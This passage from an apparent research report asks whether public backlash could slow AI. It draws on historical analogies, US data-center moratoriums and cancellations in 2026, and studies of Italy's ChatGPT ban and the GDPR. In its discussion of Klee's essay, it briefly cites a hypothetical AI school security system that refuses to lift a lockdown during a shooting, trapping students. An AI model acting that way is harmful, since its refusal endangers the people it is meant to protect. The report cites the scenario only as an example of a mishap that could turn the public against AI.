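Europe's freeze on GM approvals lasted less than six years. It ended on May 19, 2004, when the European Commission approved a sweet corn for food use after ministers had failed to agree (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). European patent filings in the field appear to have been slower ever since, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The European Parliament adopted a regulation for newer gene-editing techniques only in June 2026 (Meshaka, 2026, *NGT Regulation*).

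The closest equivalent for AI would be a large market that stopped accepting new models. Developers might then cut even unrestricted research, but only if they couldn't earn enough elsewhere. The large seed companies could earn enough elsewhere, and they moved trials abroad. Lheureux and Menrad thought small companies would have more trouble recovering because they had already scaled down their programs.

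### Gene therapy and stem cells

Gene therapy's long delay after a patient's death is poor evidence of what public hostility can do. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of a gene he lacked. Investigators found that the team had broken safety rules, and the press gave heavy coverage to the lead scientist's stake in a company that stood to profit. In January 2000, the Food and Drug Administration halted the university's gene therapy trials. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for sale until 2017.

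Gelsinger's death was not the only cause of the 18-year wait. In 2002 and 2003, children in a French trial developed leukemia because the treatment had disrupted their genes, and the FDA paused about 30 American trials in response. The early viruses were dangerous, and scientists needed years to develop better ones. The FDA was responding at least as much to a safety failure as to public anger, so only part of the episode counts as a backlash.

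Research on human embryonic stem cells allows a cleaner measurement of the effect of public opposition. Many religious conservatives objected to the research because obtaining the cells destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed, but scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to track who was building on the field's key discoveries. They estimated that American output was 35% to 40% lower than it would have been without the policy, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. A 40% shortfall over two and a half years would amount to about one year of lost research.

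American output recovered well before President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. Elite universities and scientists with foreign partners led the recovery, presumably because they could most easily find other money. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. The largest AI companies have far more funding of their own than any university, so losing one source of money would probably hurt them less than it would hurt smaller laboratories.

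### The AI winters

AI has lost funding before, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's science funding council and concluded that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". American agencies also cut their support in the 1970s. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarizes the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation of the second winter, in the 1980s. Hendler thinks the American cuts took five to ten years to have their full effect because approved projects were allowed to finish first. He also blames cheaper hardware, which upset the field's established order, and AI researchers who disowned expert systems, programs that had succeeded in business.

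None of this was a backlash in the sense used here. Lighthill was an expert telling a funder that AI did too little, while many of today's opponents fear that it will do too much. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, also lists the AI winters separately from technologies that people declined to pursue for fear of harming others.

The distinction between an AI winter and a backlash helps predict how a slump would end. Better results can win back disappointed investors, but they may further alarm people who expect to lose their jobs. The stock market crash of November 2026, which followed an estimate that AI spending would far exceed revenue, looks more like the start of a winter than the result of a backlash. For some purposes, economists who model AI investment can treat both as sudden losses of value.

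Hendler's lag also suggests that research might not slow until years after funding is cut. The lag might be shorter today, since private investors can withdraw faster than a government agency with grants already under way.

### Klee's argument for a delay of decades

Klee wrote for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20%. His essay argues for cutting that to 2%, in five steps:

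1. Before anyone builds AGI, less capable systems will take over tasks that people now do.
2. One of these systems will cause a widely reported mishap or take part in a frightening military action.
3. The public will turn against AI in general, and governments will regulate it heavily.
4. The new rules will make AI as slow and expensive to develop as a new drug, or even a nuclear plant.
5. China will restrict AI too, because its officials will see a threat to their own control.

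The first two steps are easy to accept. Klee, for example, imagines a school security system that refuses to lift a lockdown during a shooting, so students can't escape. Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that the third step can happen without an accident. But accidents and errors with self-driving cars and facial recognition did not halt AI as a whole.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, where Klee uses nuclear power as the model and dates its "real decline" to after Three Mile Island. Since reactor orders had already fallen by 90% between 1973 and 1975, the example doesn't show that an accident can stop an industry that is still growing fast. Klee also concedes that none of his imagined mishaps would end AI development by itself.

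The historical record also counts against the fifth step. China expanded GM cotton during Europe's freeze, and its nuclear output has grown by almost 800% in two decades while American output stayed flat, according to Pielke. Klee's better evidence is that the Chinese government has cracked down on its own technology companies at great economic cost. It might do so again if it came to see AI as a rival power, but it would then be acting on its own fears, regardless of what Western voters wanted.

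His number also requires each step to be nearly certain. To lower the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%, a backlash would have to prevent AGI in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then. With five steps, each would need a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it. If each had a probability of 70%, which would still be a bold forecast, the chance of all five happening would be 17%, and the probability of AGI by 2043 would fall only to about 17%.

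Differences between the industries also weaken the analogy. Utilities in the 1970s had more capacity than they could use, while AI developers in 2026 were short of computing power and electricity. Opposition is more effective against a project whose owner already has doubts. AI developers could begin to have such doubts if revenue keeps falling short of spending, which would make their position more like that of the utilities in 1975.

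AI also pays back investors faster than nuclear power does. In a discussion of the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one contributor argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which makes it harder to persuade politicians to adopt strict rules. A reactor takes nearly seven and a half years on average from the start of construction to commercial operation, so its investors face many more hearings and elections before they earn anything. Faster payback helps software more than it helps data centers, which are expensive, stay in one place and need local permits.

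Military rivalry could further weaken the effect of public opposition, because governments will pay for a technology they consider vital to defense even when it is unpopular or unprofitable. The US Navy kept building nuclear submarines through the decades when utilities ordered no reactors. Klee disagrees, expecting AI to develop as slowly as a fighter jet once it becomes a military technology. The submarine program is evidence against this, though a military takeover might still slow AI products for the public.

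### Choosing cases by their outcome

Anyone arguing from history can pick the example that suits them. In May 2026, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* mentioned the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s but failed to stop their spread, and the protesters who helped slow nuclear power. Neither example shows how likely the AI backlash is to succeed. The four cases above have the same weakness, because each is well known for having been slowed.

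In some less famous cases, opposition caused only a brief delay. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because it worried that microbes might escape. It lifted the moratorium within a year and adopted safety rules. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

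The most systematic attempt to collect such evidence is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but declined it because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then study the promising ones. By 2023 they had completed three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The project excludes technologies that overcame their opponents, so its cases can help explain how opposition succeeds but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

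Nuclear power is the most relevant precedent for how public opposition could slow data centers. AI Impacts describes local opposition that grew into a national movement, helped by accidents that served as warnings. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by refusing nuclear power. American investment in AI was about $600 billion in 2026, and investors presumably expect to get more than that back, so the temptation to continue with AI is much greater.

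However, a large benefit doesn't guarantee that a technology goes ahead. AI Impacts values deliberate-infection trials for COVID-19 vaccines at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, yet ethics boards resisted them. But the members of those boards would have received none of that money, whereas an AI developer that holds back gives up its own profits.

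## Local opposition to data centers and how much construction it has stopped

Local opposition has stopped many proposed data centers in the United States but has delayed little of the construction due to finish by the end of 2027. At least $260 billion of projects were canceled after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis checked moratoriums against individual projects and expected the moratoriums to delay about 2.3 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The firm expects 38 GW to open in 2027. The two findings are compatible because most canceled projects were at an early stage and a moratorium is only one of several ways to stop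 a data center.

### How residents stop a data center

A data center usually needs several approvals, and residents can contest each one. If the land is zoned for farming or housing, the developer needs a rezoning, which elected officials vote on after a public hearing. Even on industrial land, local law may require a special permit, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions on noise and water. A developer who wants city services may also need the city to annex the land, as Project Blue's developer did. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends both special permits and outright bans.

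Local governments can act quickly. In February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, blocked a small data center less than two weeks after the proposal became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The council removed data centers from the uses allowed on the site. More than 300 people had come to a meeting room built for 80.

Lawsuits take longer, but they can stop much larger projects. In July, Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre development near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have begun suing too.

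Opponents can also go to state electricity regulators. In Georgia, an elected commission sets the main utility's terms for supplying data centers, and Democrats won a majority on it in November. But state control can also weaken a local vote. About 82% of voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX, but a state board will decide on the project's 800-megawatt gas plant, according to Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy and data center projects.

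A moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications while they write permanent rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) distinguishes two legal forms. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the list of permitted uses and requires the same notice and hearings as any zoning change. A police-power ordinance restricts an activity in the name of public health or safety. It is easier to adopt, but a court may strike it down for really regulating land use.

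The typical moratorium lasts a year. Longer ones can survive in court. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of building pauses around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. State law often sets a tighter limit. Utah allows six months at first, and Virginia and Pennsylvania allow no local moratoriums at all, according to Bommarito. In 2025, West Virginia barred its local governments from imposing any laws of their own on data centers.

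### Amazon's campus in Ashburn

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data center buildings, and taxes on them supplied roughly 39% of its budget in fiscal 2026. Early that year Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, in the same county. It paid about four times the assessed value because the zoning seemed to allow data centers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). In late July Amazon filed plans for four buildings with more than 800,000 square feet.

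Many residents opposed Amazon's plan to build data centers on the site, and Juli Briskman, a county supervisor, promised to fight it "every step of the way". By September the chair of the county board was meeting with Amazon because the two sides disagreed about what the law allowed there. In October Amazon agreed never to build data centers on the land, to use most of it for housing and other development, and not to sue. It also promised the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing.

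The county did this without a moratorium. Bommarito notes that Loudoun had already concluded it had no power to impose one and had begun requiring special approval for data centers instead. Amazon might have won in court, but it would have spent time and money fighting a county where it has invested more than $63 billion since 2011.

Ashburn is a partial exception to Knuhtsen and colleagues' finding that opposition rarely stops a project with substantial funding. Amazon had already spent $427 million, though on land that it can still develop. The withdrawal came less than three months after the site plan, so Amazon had time to look for another site before it would have needed the buildings.

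### Counts of stopped projects

Three organizations publish the most widely quoted totals. Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on the political risks to data centers, adds up the announced value of projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the research arm of Heatmap News, uses public records and financial information to count projects canceled after sustained opposition. Relae counts projects that stopped because of community pressure, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

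| Count | Period | Outcome | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
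| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called the first quarter's total the largest on record and part of a lasting change. The second quarter's total was about half as large, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter but rose only from 833 to 843 in the second. Half of Heatmap's nine-month total came from the third quarter, which suggests that cancellations then accelerated.

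Relae found half as much canceled investment in that quarter as Heatmap did. Heatmap considers even its own figure too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The two may disagree about which withdrawals to attribute to opposition. A single campus can also be worth tens of billions of dollars, so including or omitting a few projects changes the total a lot. This uncertainty makes the quarterly figures a poor guide to whether opposition is speeding up.

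Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects in its totals, but its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, also gave separate figures. Over the two years it covered, only $18 billion of projects were blocked, while $46 billion were delayed. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation, so the blocked share has probably risen since that report.

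A planned SpaceX project offers a rough way to convert Heatmap's $260 billion into gigawatts, for comparison with forecasts. The $24 billion data center in Texas would have a gas plant of about 750 megawatts, which works out to about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $260 billion would pay for about 8 gigawatts. The true capacity could be much higher, because some announced budgets cover the buildings but not the chips inside them.

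Counts of moratoriums can overstate how many pauses on data centers are in force. Bommarito used AI agents to collect about 4,400 documents and found 222 moratoriums in 30 states by April 2026. Most were on data centers, but the list also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), the website for the same dataset, shows that only 148 were in force. Another 24 were proposals, and local governments had replaced or rescinded the remaining 50 or let them expire.

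The number of local measures has grown, however. Of the 213 measures with a recorded date, local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. By September, SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 400 local measures, of which more than 300 had taken effect.

### Checking each project against each moratorium

SemiAnalysis analysts, helped by AI agents, compared each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects to estimate how much data center capacity would open late. They found about 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local moratoriums and expected delays to only about 1.5 GW of it. They expected New York's statewide pause to delay another 0.8 GW. The 2.3 GW total comes from three projects and equals about 6% of the capacity the firm expects to open in 2027.

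According to the analysis, a moratorium delays a project only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It covers the piece of land in question.
2. It covers data centers of that kind, and the developer can't work around it.
3. The project still needs an approval that the moratorium freezes.
4. The moratorium is in force when the developer needs that approval.
5. Nothing else, such as a lawsuit or a wait for equipment, would hold up the project for at least as long.

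Most moratoriums fail at least one of these tests. Michigan had 45 moratoriums, but they could affect almost no planned capacity, and a Google campus in the state sits on land already zoned for data processing. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of SpaceX's planned data center from its city limits, so its moratorium does not apply there.

A pause did work in one Pennsylvania township, which adopted it before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special permit. The pause pushed local approval into 2027. NorthPoint has not given up and may have a good legal case, since Pennsylvania is one of the two states where Bommarito says local moratoriums are unlawful, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than the pause.

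The fifth condition makes the result depend on today's shortages. A one-year moratorium does not delay a developer who must already wait two years for a turbine. If turbines became easier to buy, the same moratorium would delay the project, even if opposition had not grown.

SemiAnalysis' estimate is also a forecast, and the firm covered local measures in only 17 states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The states SemiAnalysis left out may have few large projects, but its audit could have missed some delays there. The audit also left out the Texas permit freeze, which began on September 21.

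### Why the two kinds of count differ

SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.3 GW understates the effect of local opposition because it covers only moratoriums and similar pauses. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments rejected seven, developers withdrew five, and zoning bans stopped only four. Heatmap would count Amazon's Ashburn project as canceled, but SemiAnalysis' audit would not include it because Loudoun had no moratorium. Still, SemiAnalysis says its forecast for American construction as a whole "barely moved" in a year, which suggests that refusals and withdrawals have not reduced near-term capacity much either.

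Many proposals were also unlikely to be built even without local opposition. Developers have asked American utilities for more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of power, and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of those requests highly speculative. If residents defeat such a project, Heatmap can count its full announced cost, but SemiAnalysis doesn't lower its forecast because it never expected the project to open.

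The gap is large in Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it left projects totaling 302 GW out of its first round of studies and put only 66 GW in its top tier, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

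Some requests for power are duplicates. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) notes that Texas now makes applicants disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state. If a developer applies in three counties, is turned down in two and builds in the third, that counts as two cancellations even though no capacity was lost. A project could also be counted twice if it is delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next.

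Shortages of equipment and power explain some of the rest. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) identifies them as the main constraints behind Sightline Climate's forecast of late openings. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported that in February Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects. A developer that can't get transformers may also cite local opposition when it withdraws, and public records often don't show which cause mattered more.

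Neither method captures projects that developers never propose. Some places now restrict data centers before anyone has applied to build one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Archie Hall of *The Economist*, quoted by Tom's Hardware, thinks moratoriums have more effect by deterring new projects than by delaying existing ones. He guesses that this affects where companies build more than it affects whether they build.

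### State pauses in New York and Texas

A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a local one because a developer can't escape it by moving to the next county. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. Legislatures have been more reluctant to act. According to S&P Global, 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction by July, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

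Texas matters far more than New York because developers want to build so much there. SemiAnalysis expects the state to supply close to 30% of the capacity the country adds in 2028, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers that wanted to join the grid, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers, which also affected projects that planned to generate their own power instead of using the grid.

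The agency did not fully carry out the order. An automated system kept issuing construction permits for another month, and the agency later suspended those issued to 17 data centers, according to Hawking (2026) in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Ten days later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. Foxhall (2026) reported in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that the agency then resumed normal reviews. It was issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first went to SpaceX's $24 billion project, and the agency has approved several others since.

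Texas resumed issuing permits, but The National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had resumed approving grid connections. Reports that the state had lifted its freeze on 1,800 projects were therefore only partly right, because that number refers to requests for grid power. The audit was also unfinished when the permits resumed. ERCOT is due to report on December 10, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss the results a week later. For now, the change mainly helps projects that will have their own power plants, such as SpaceX's. About 45 GW, or roughly half, of the capacity planned in Texas includes on-site gas, according to Cleanview.

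The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. When it ended, developers had about nine weeks to obtain permits before Hinojosa was due to take office on January 19. She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Her promised pause may therefore lead some developers to apply sooner, though it may delay later applications.

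Hinojosa wants her pause to last until the legislature passes new rules. A pause starting on her first day would last more than four months if it ended with the regular session on May 31, and more than seven if it continued until September 1, when a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks would take effect. A majority of the state senate already supports that bill, so a deal is plausible. Barkin and colleagues thought some projects could tolerate a short interruption, but that a campus being rushed to open in 2027 might not be able to absorb a longer one.

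### The votes of November 2026

Ballotpedia counted 41 local elections with data centers on the ballot. Cleanview found from unofficial returns that the side favoring limits won at least 36. Some measures banned data centers, while others paused them or limited their size. The city of Oregon, Ohio, for example, capped them at 25 megawatts.

Among projects of known size, these measures directly affect only about 1.6 to 1.9 GW, most of it from a single 1.4 GW Meta campus in Piqua, Ohio. About 67% of Piqua's voters backed a charter amendment targeting the campus. Voters also removed the mayor and two other commissioners from office. The removals may influence officials elsewhere more than the amendment itself, because council members who have seen colleagues lose their seats have a strong reason to reject the next application, even where no moratorium exists.

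The elections for governor could affect much more capacity. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Developers plan 158.6 GW of data centers in those states, 41% of the national total, and more than half of that 158.6 GW is in Texas. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia promised a pause on all new construction. Amy Acton in Ohio supports one that would end when developers meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs.

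The 158.6 GW is the capacity that pauses could affect, not a forecast of how much would be lost. It includes speculative projects, and most of the promised pauses would end once new rules are in place. Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated that if every candidate who supported a pause won, their states would contain about 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028. That is about a fifth of Cleanview's figure, mainly because it covers only what SemiAnalysis expects to open in that one year. Even within the 30 GW, a pause would delay only projects that still needed a state permit.

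Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data center construction. It has little chance while Trump is president, since he has urged developers to pay communities and "get them built". A bill that would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades passed a House committee 52 to 0 in July, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Congress is therefore more likely to raise costs for data centers than to halt their construction.

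### Construction so far, and forecasts for 2028

Satellite images measure construction more directly than announcements do. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses them to record when foundations and steel appear. Developers started building 11.7 GW of capacity from April through June 2026 and 8.4 GW from July through September, a fall of 28%. The July through September figure was still 55% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

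Opposition may have contributed to the fall, but cancellations in the same quarter probably did not cause it, since most of the canceled projects would not have been ready to start. In October developers began building another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of that, so small changes in timing can change the figures a lot. The largest was a 720-megawatt building for Anthropic in West Virginia, which had barred local governments from regulating data centers.

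About 58 GW was under construction by then, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Moratoriums rarely apply to projects already under construction, so SemiAnalysis considers the capacity due in 2027 largely secure. It is less confident about 2028, when it expects the country to add 62.2 GW, because developers have not started building most of it. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. ABI sells advice to the suppliers it is warning, but its reasoning fits the other evidence because it also expects projects already under way to go ahead. If the new pauses reduce construction, the effect should appear first in the monthly construction starts for 2027, and in completed capacity at least a year later.

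### Europe and Asia

All the totals above cover only the United States, so they can't show whether opposition is growing as fast elsewhere. In Finland, Google had to halt construction of two data centers after local protests led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*. ABI expects some large American projects to move to the Nordic countries, Canada or the Gulf, but the Finnish case suggests they could meet similar resistance there.

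Luccioni and LaCroix mention a pause in Thailand, while neighboring Malaysia continues to attract large projects. Google announced plans to invest $15 billion there in the week of the American elections. Cleanview calls the timing a coincidence, and planning an investment of that size takes far longer than a few days. If American states keep their pauses for years, though, some of the construction they turn away could move to countries that still welcome data centers.

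## Bans, laws and investigations: their measured effect on AI products and investment

Government action against AI has so far harmed users and small companies more than it has harmed the leading developers. When Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, programmers there produced about 6% less, and OpenAI restored the service after changing its privacy notices and age checks. Europe's data protection law seems to have reduced investment in young technology companies, although economists are unsure by how much. The American lawsuits and investigations of 2026 have had little time to affect AI products or investment.

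### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI discovered a fault that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it was doing to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI then blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a European legal bulletin.

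The Garante set out its terms on April 12 (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to training on their data, and ask users their age. The company could submit its plan for a stronger age check later. The service returned on April 28, two days before the deadline.

The Garante was enforcing privacy law after a data leak, so the suspension was hardly a public backlash. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no earlier press article hinting at a ban. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini soon added political pressure to lift the suspension, saying he hoped Italian companies could use the tool again as soon as possible. The episode is therefore good evidence of the effects of losing an AI product, but not of how public anger leads to a ban.

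Two teams measured how Italy's ban affected programmers and got different results. Both used public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in neighboring or similar countries over the same days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italians' output, except that fewer of them closed "issues" (reported bugs and requests). On an average day, 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban lowered that share by almost half a percentage point.

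For two business days after losing access to ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to code whose faults they could not recognize. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a brief drop in output instead, so the result depends a good deal on the sample and the measure.

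*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers 88,022 developers over four months, including the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Developers' productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to France and Portugal, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. After ChatGPT returned, Italian developers reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. This plausibly explains the different averages, but it explains less well why beginners gained from the ban in one study and lost the most in the other. Both results could be right, since the beginners' gain was already shrinking by the end of Kreitmeir and Raschky's four days.

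A 6.4% loss over four weeks comes to a little more than one working day per developer. The average includes people who never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it probably lost more. Developers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, so a ban on all such tools would have caused a larger loss. Neither study covers private code, which includes much of what companies write.

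Many Italians also looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky show that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and then faded over three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher that week. These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT. Getting back in was probably harder for employees than for people at home, because many companies forbid such tools on their networks.

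### The fall in exposed companies' shares

Investors seemed to react to the ban much more strongly than the programming studies would justify. Bertomeu and colleagues sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up. During the ban, shares in the more exposed companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones, after a comparison with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

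Four weeks without a chatbot cannot explain a 9% loss in value. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing an entire month's profit should reduce its value by only about 0.6%. To justify a 9% loss, investors would have had to expect the equivalent of 16 months without profit.

Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in the long run, since the exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT came back. The lack of a rebound fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that something else was depressing those shares in the same months. The team checked whether exposed companies were just more sensitive to bad news about Italy and found no similar pattern after a downgrade of the country's credit outlook in August 2022, though a check against one earlier event can't rule out every other cause.

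*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same team, focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their accuracy fell. This comparison is more convincing than the one between share prices because the companies were the same.

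None of these studies measures OpenAI's own progress. The company lost one national market for four weeks and made changes it could complete within a month.

### Data protection law and venture funding

The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, so it is the best-studied example of how a broad technology law affects funding.

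Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports an estimate by Jia, Jin and Wagman that the number of venture deals (investments in young companies) in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States after enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the paper behind that estimate, finds much smaller effects between the law's adoption and its enforcement. The losses were largest for new companies and for those that depended on data or sold to consumers, which are the companies a privacy law would be expected to affect most.

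*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors withdrew more than European investors did. The study used deals from 2014 to 2019, again with American companies as the comparison.

| Lead investor in EU deals | Change in number of deals | Change in amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| American | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| European | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

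Some American investors kept investing in Europe by joining deals that a local investor led. The probability of a deal with both European and American investors rose by about 37%. Jia and colleagues think that distant investors found it harder to judge whether a start-up complied with the law and so relied on partners who could. Two of the four authors received support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy institute.

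If investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, comparing the two probably makes Europe's loss look larger. Suppose Europe and America each begin with 100 deals and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals and the world has lost none, but Europe's total is now 18% below America's. Johnson notes this problem and adds that any other shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 would also distort the estimates. Several studies with different data find harm to small companies, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the 26% figure is much less certain.

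A still larger estimate, for smartphone apps, has a serious flaw. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47%. But Google had begun removing outdated apps from its store in 2017, and Apple's store, also covered by the law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the period after enforcement began. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they found hardly any apps outside the law's reach to use as a comparison.

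Their survey of 650 German developers gives a more direct, if smaller, sign of harm. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the harm because it missed developers who had left the business. It may also overstate it, since people who dislike a regulation may blame it for apps that were failing anyway.

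The GDPR also seems to have reduced computing. Johnson describes research on Microsoft's cloud service which found that, by the law's second year, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. This was partly the law's purpose, since it requires companies to process less personal data.

Weak enforcement limited some of the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most companies in one survey said they had not fully complied by the May 2018 deadline. Websites cut back on outside advertising and tracking services that month, but returned to their old levels within months. Regulators did not fine the advertising and tracking industry until the end of 2020. An AI law might similarly change little if companies come to expect few penalties.

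Frontier AI developers are more like the large companies that coped with the GDPR than the start-ups that struggled with it. They spend billions on computing, so a legal department that would ruin a ten-person company is a minor expense for them. If AI laws work the same way, they could reduce the number of new competitors without slowing the leaders much. Researchers can't yet directly test how the EU's AI Act, a broad law that sets duties according to risk, affects investment, because most of its requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

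### AI products that reached Europe late

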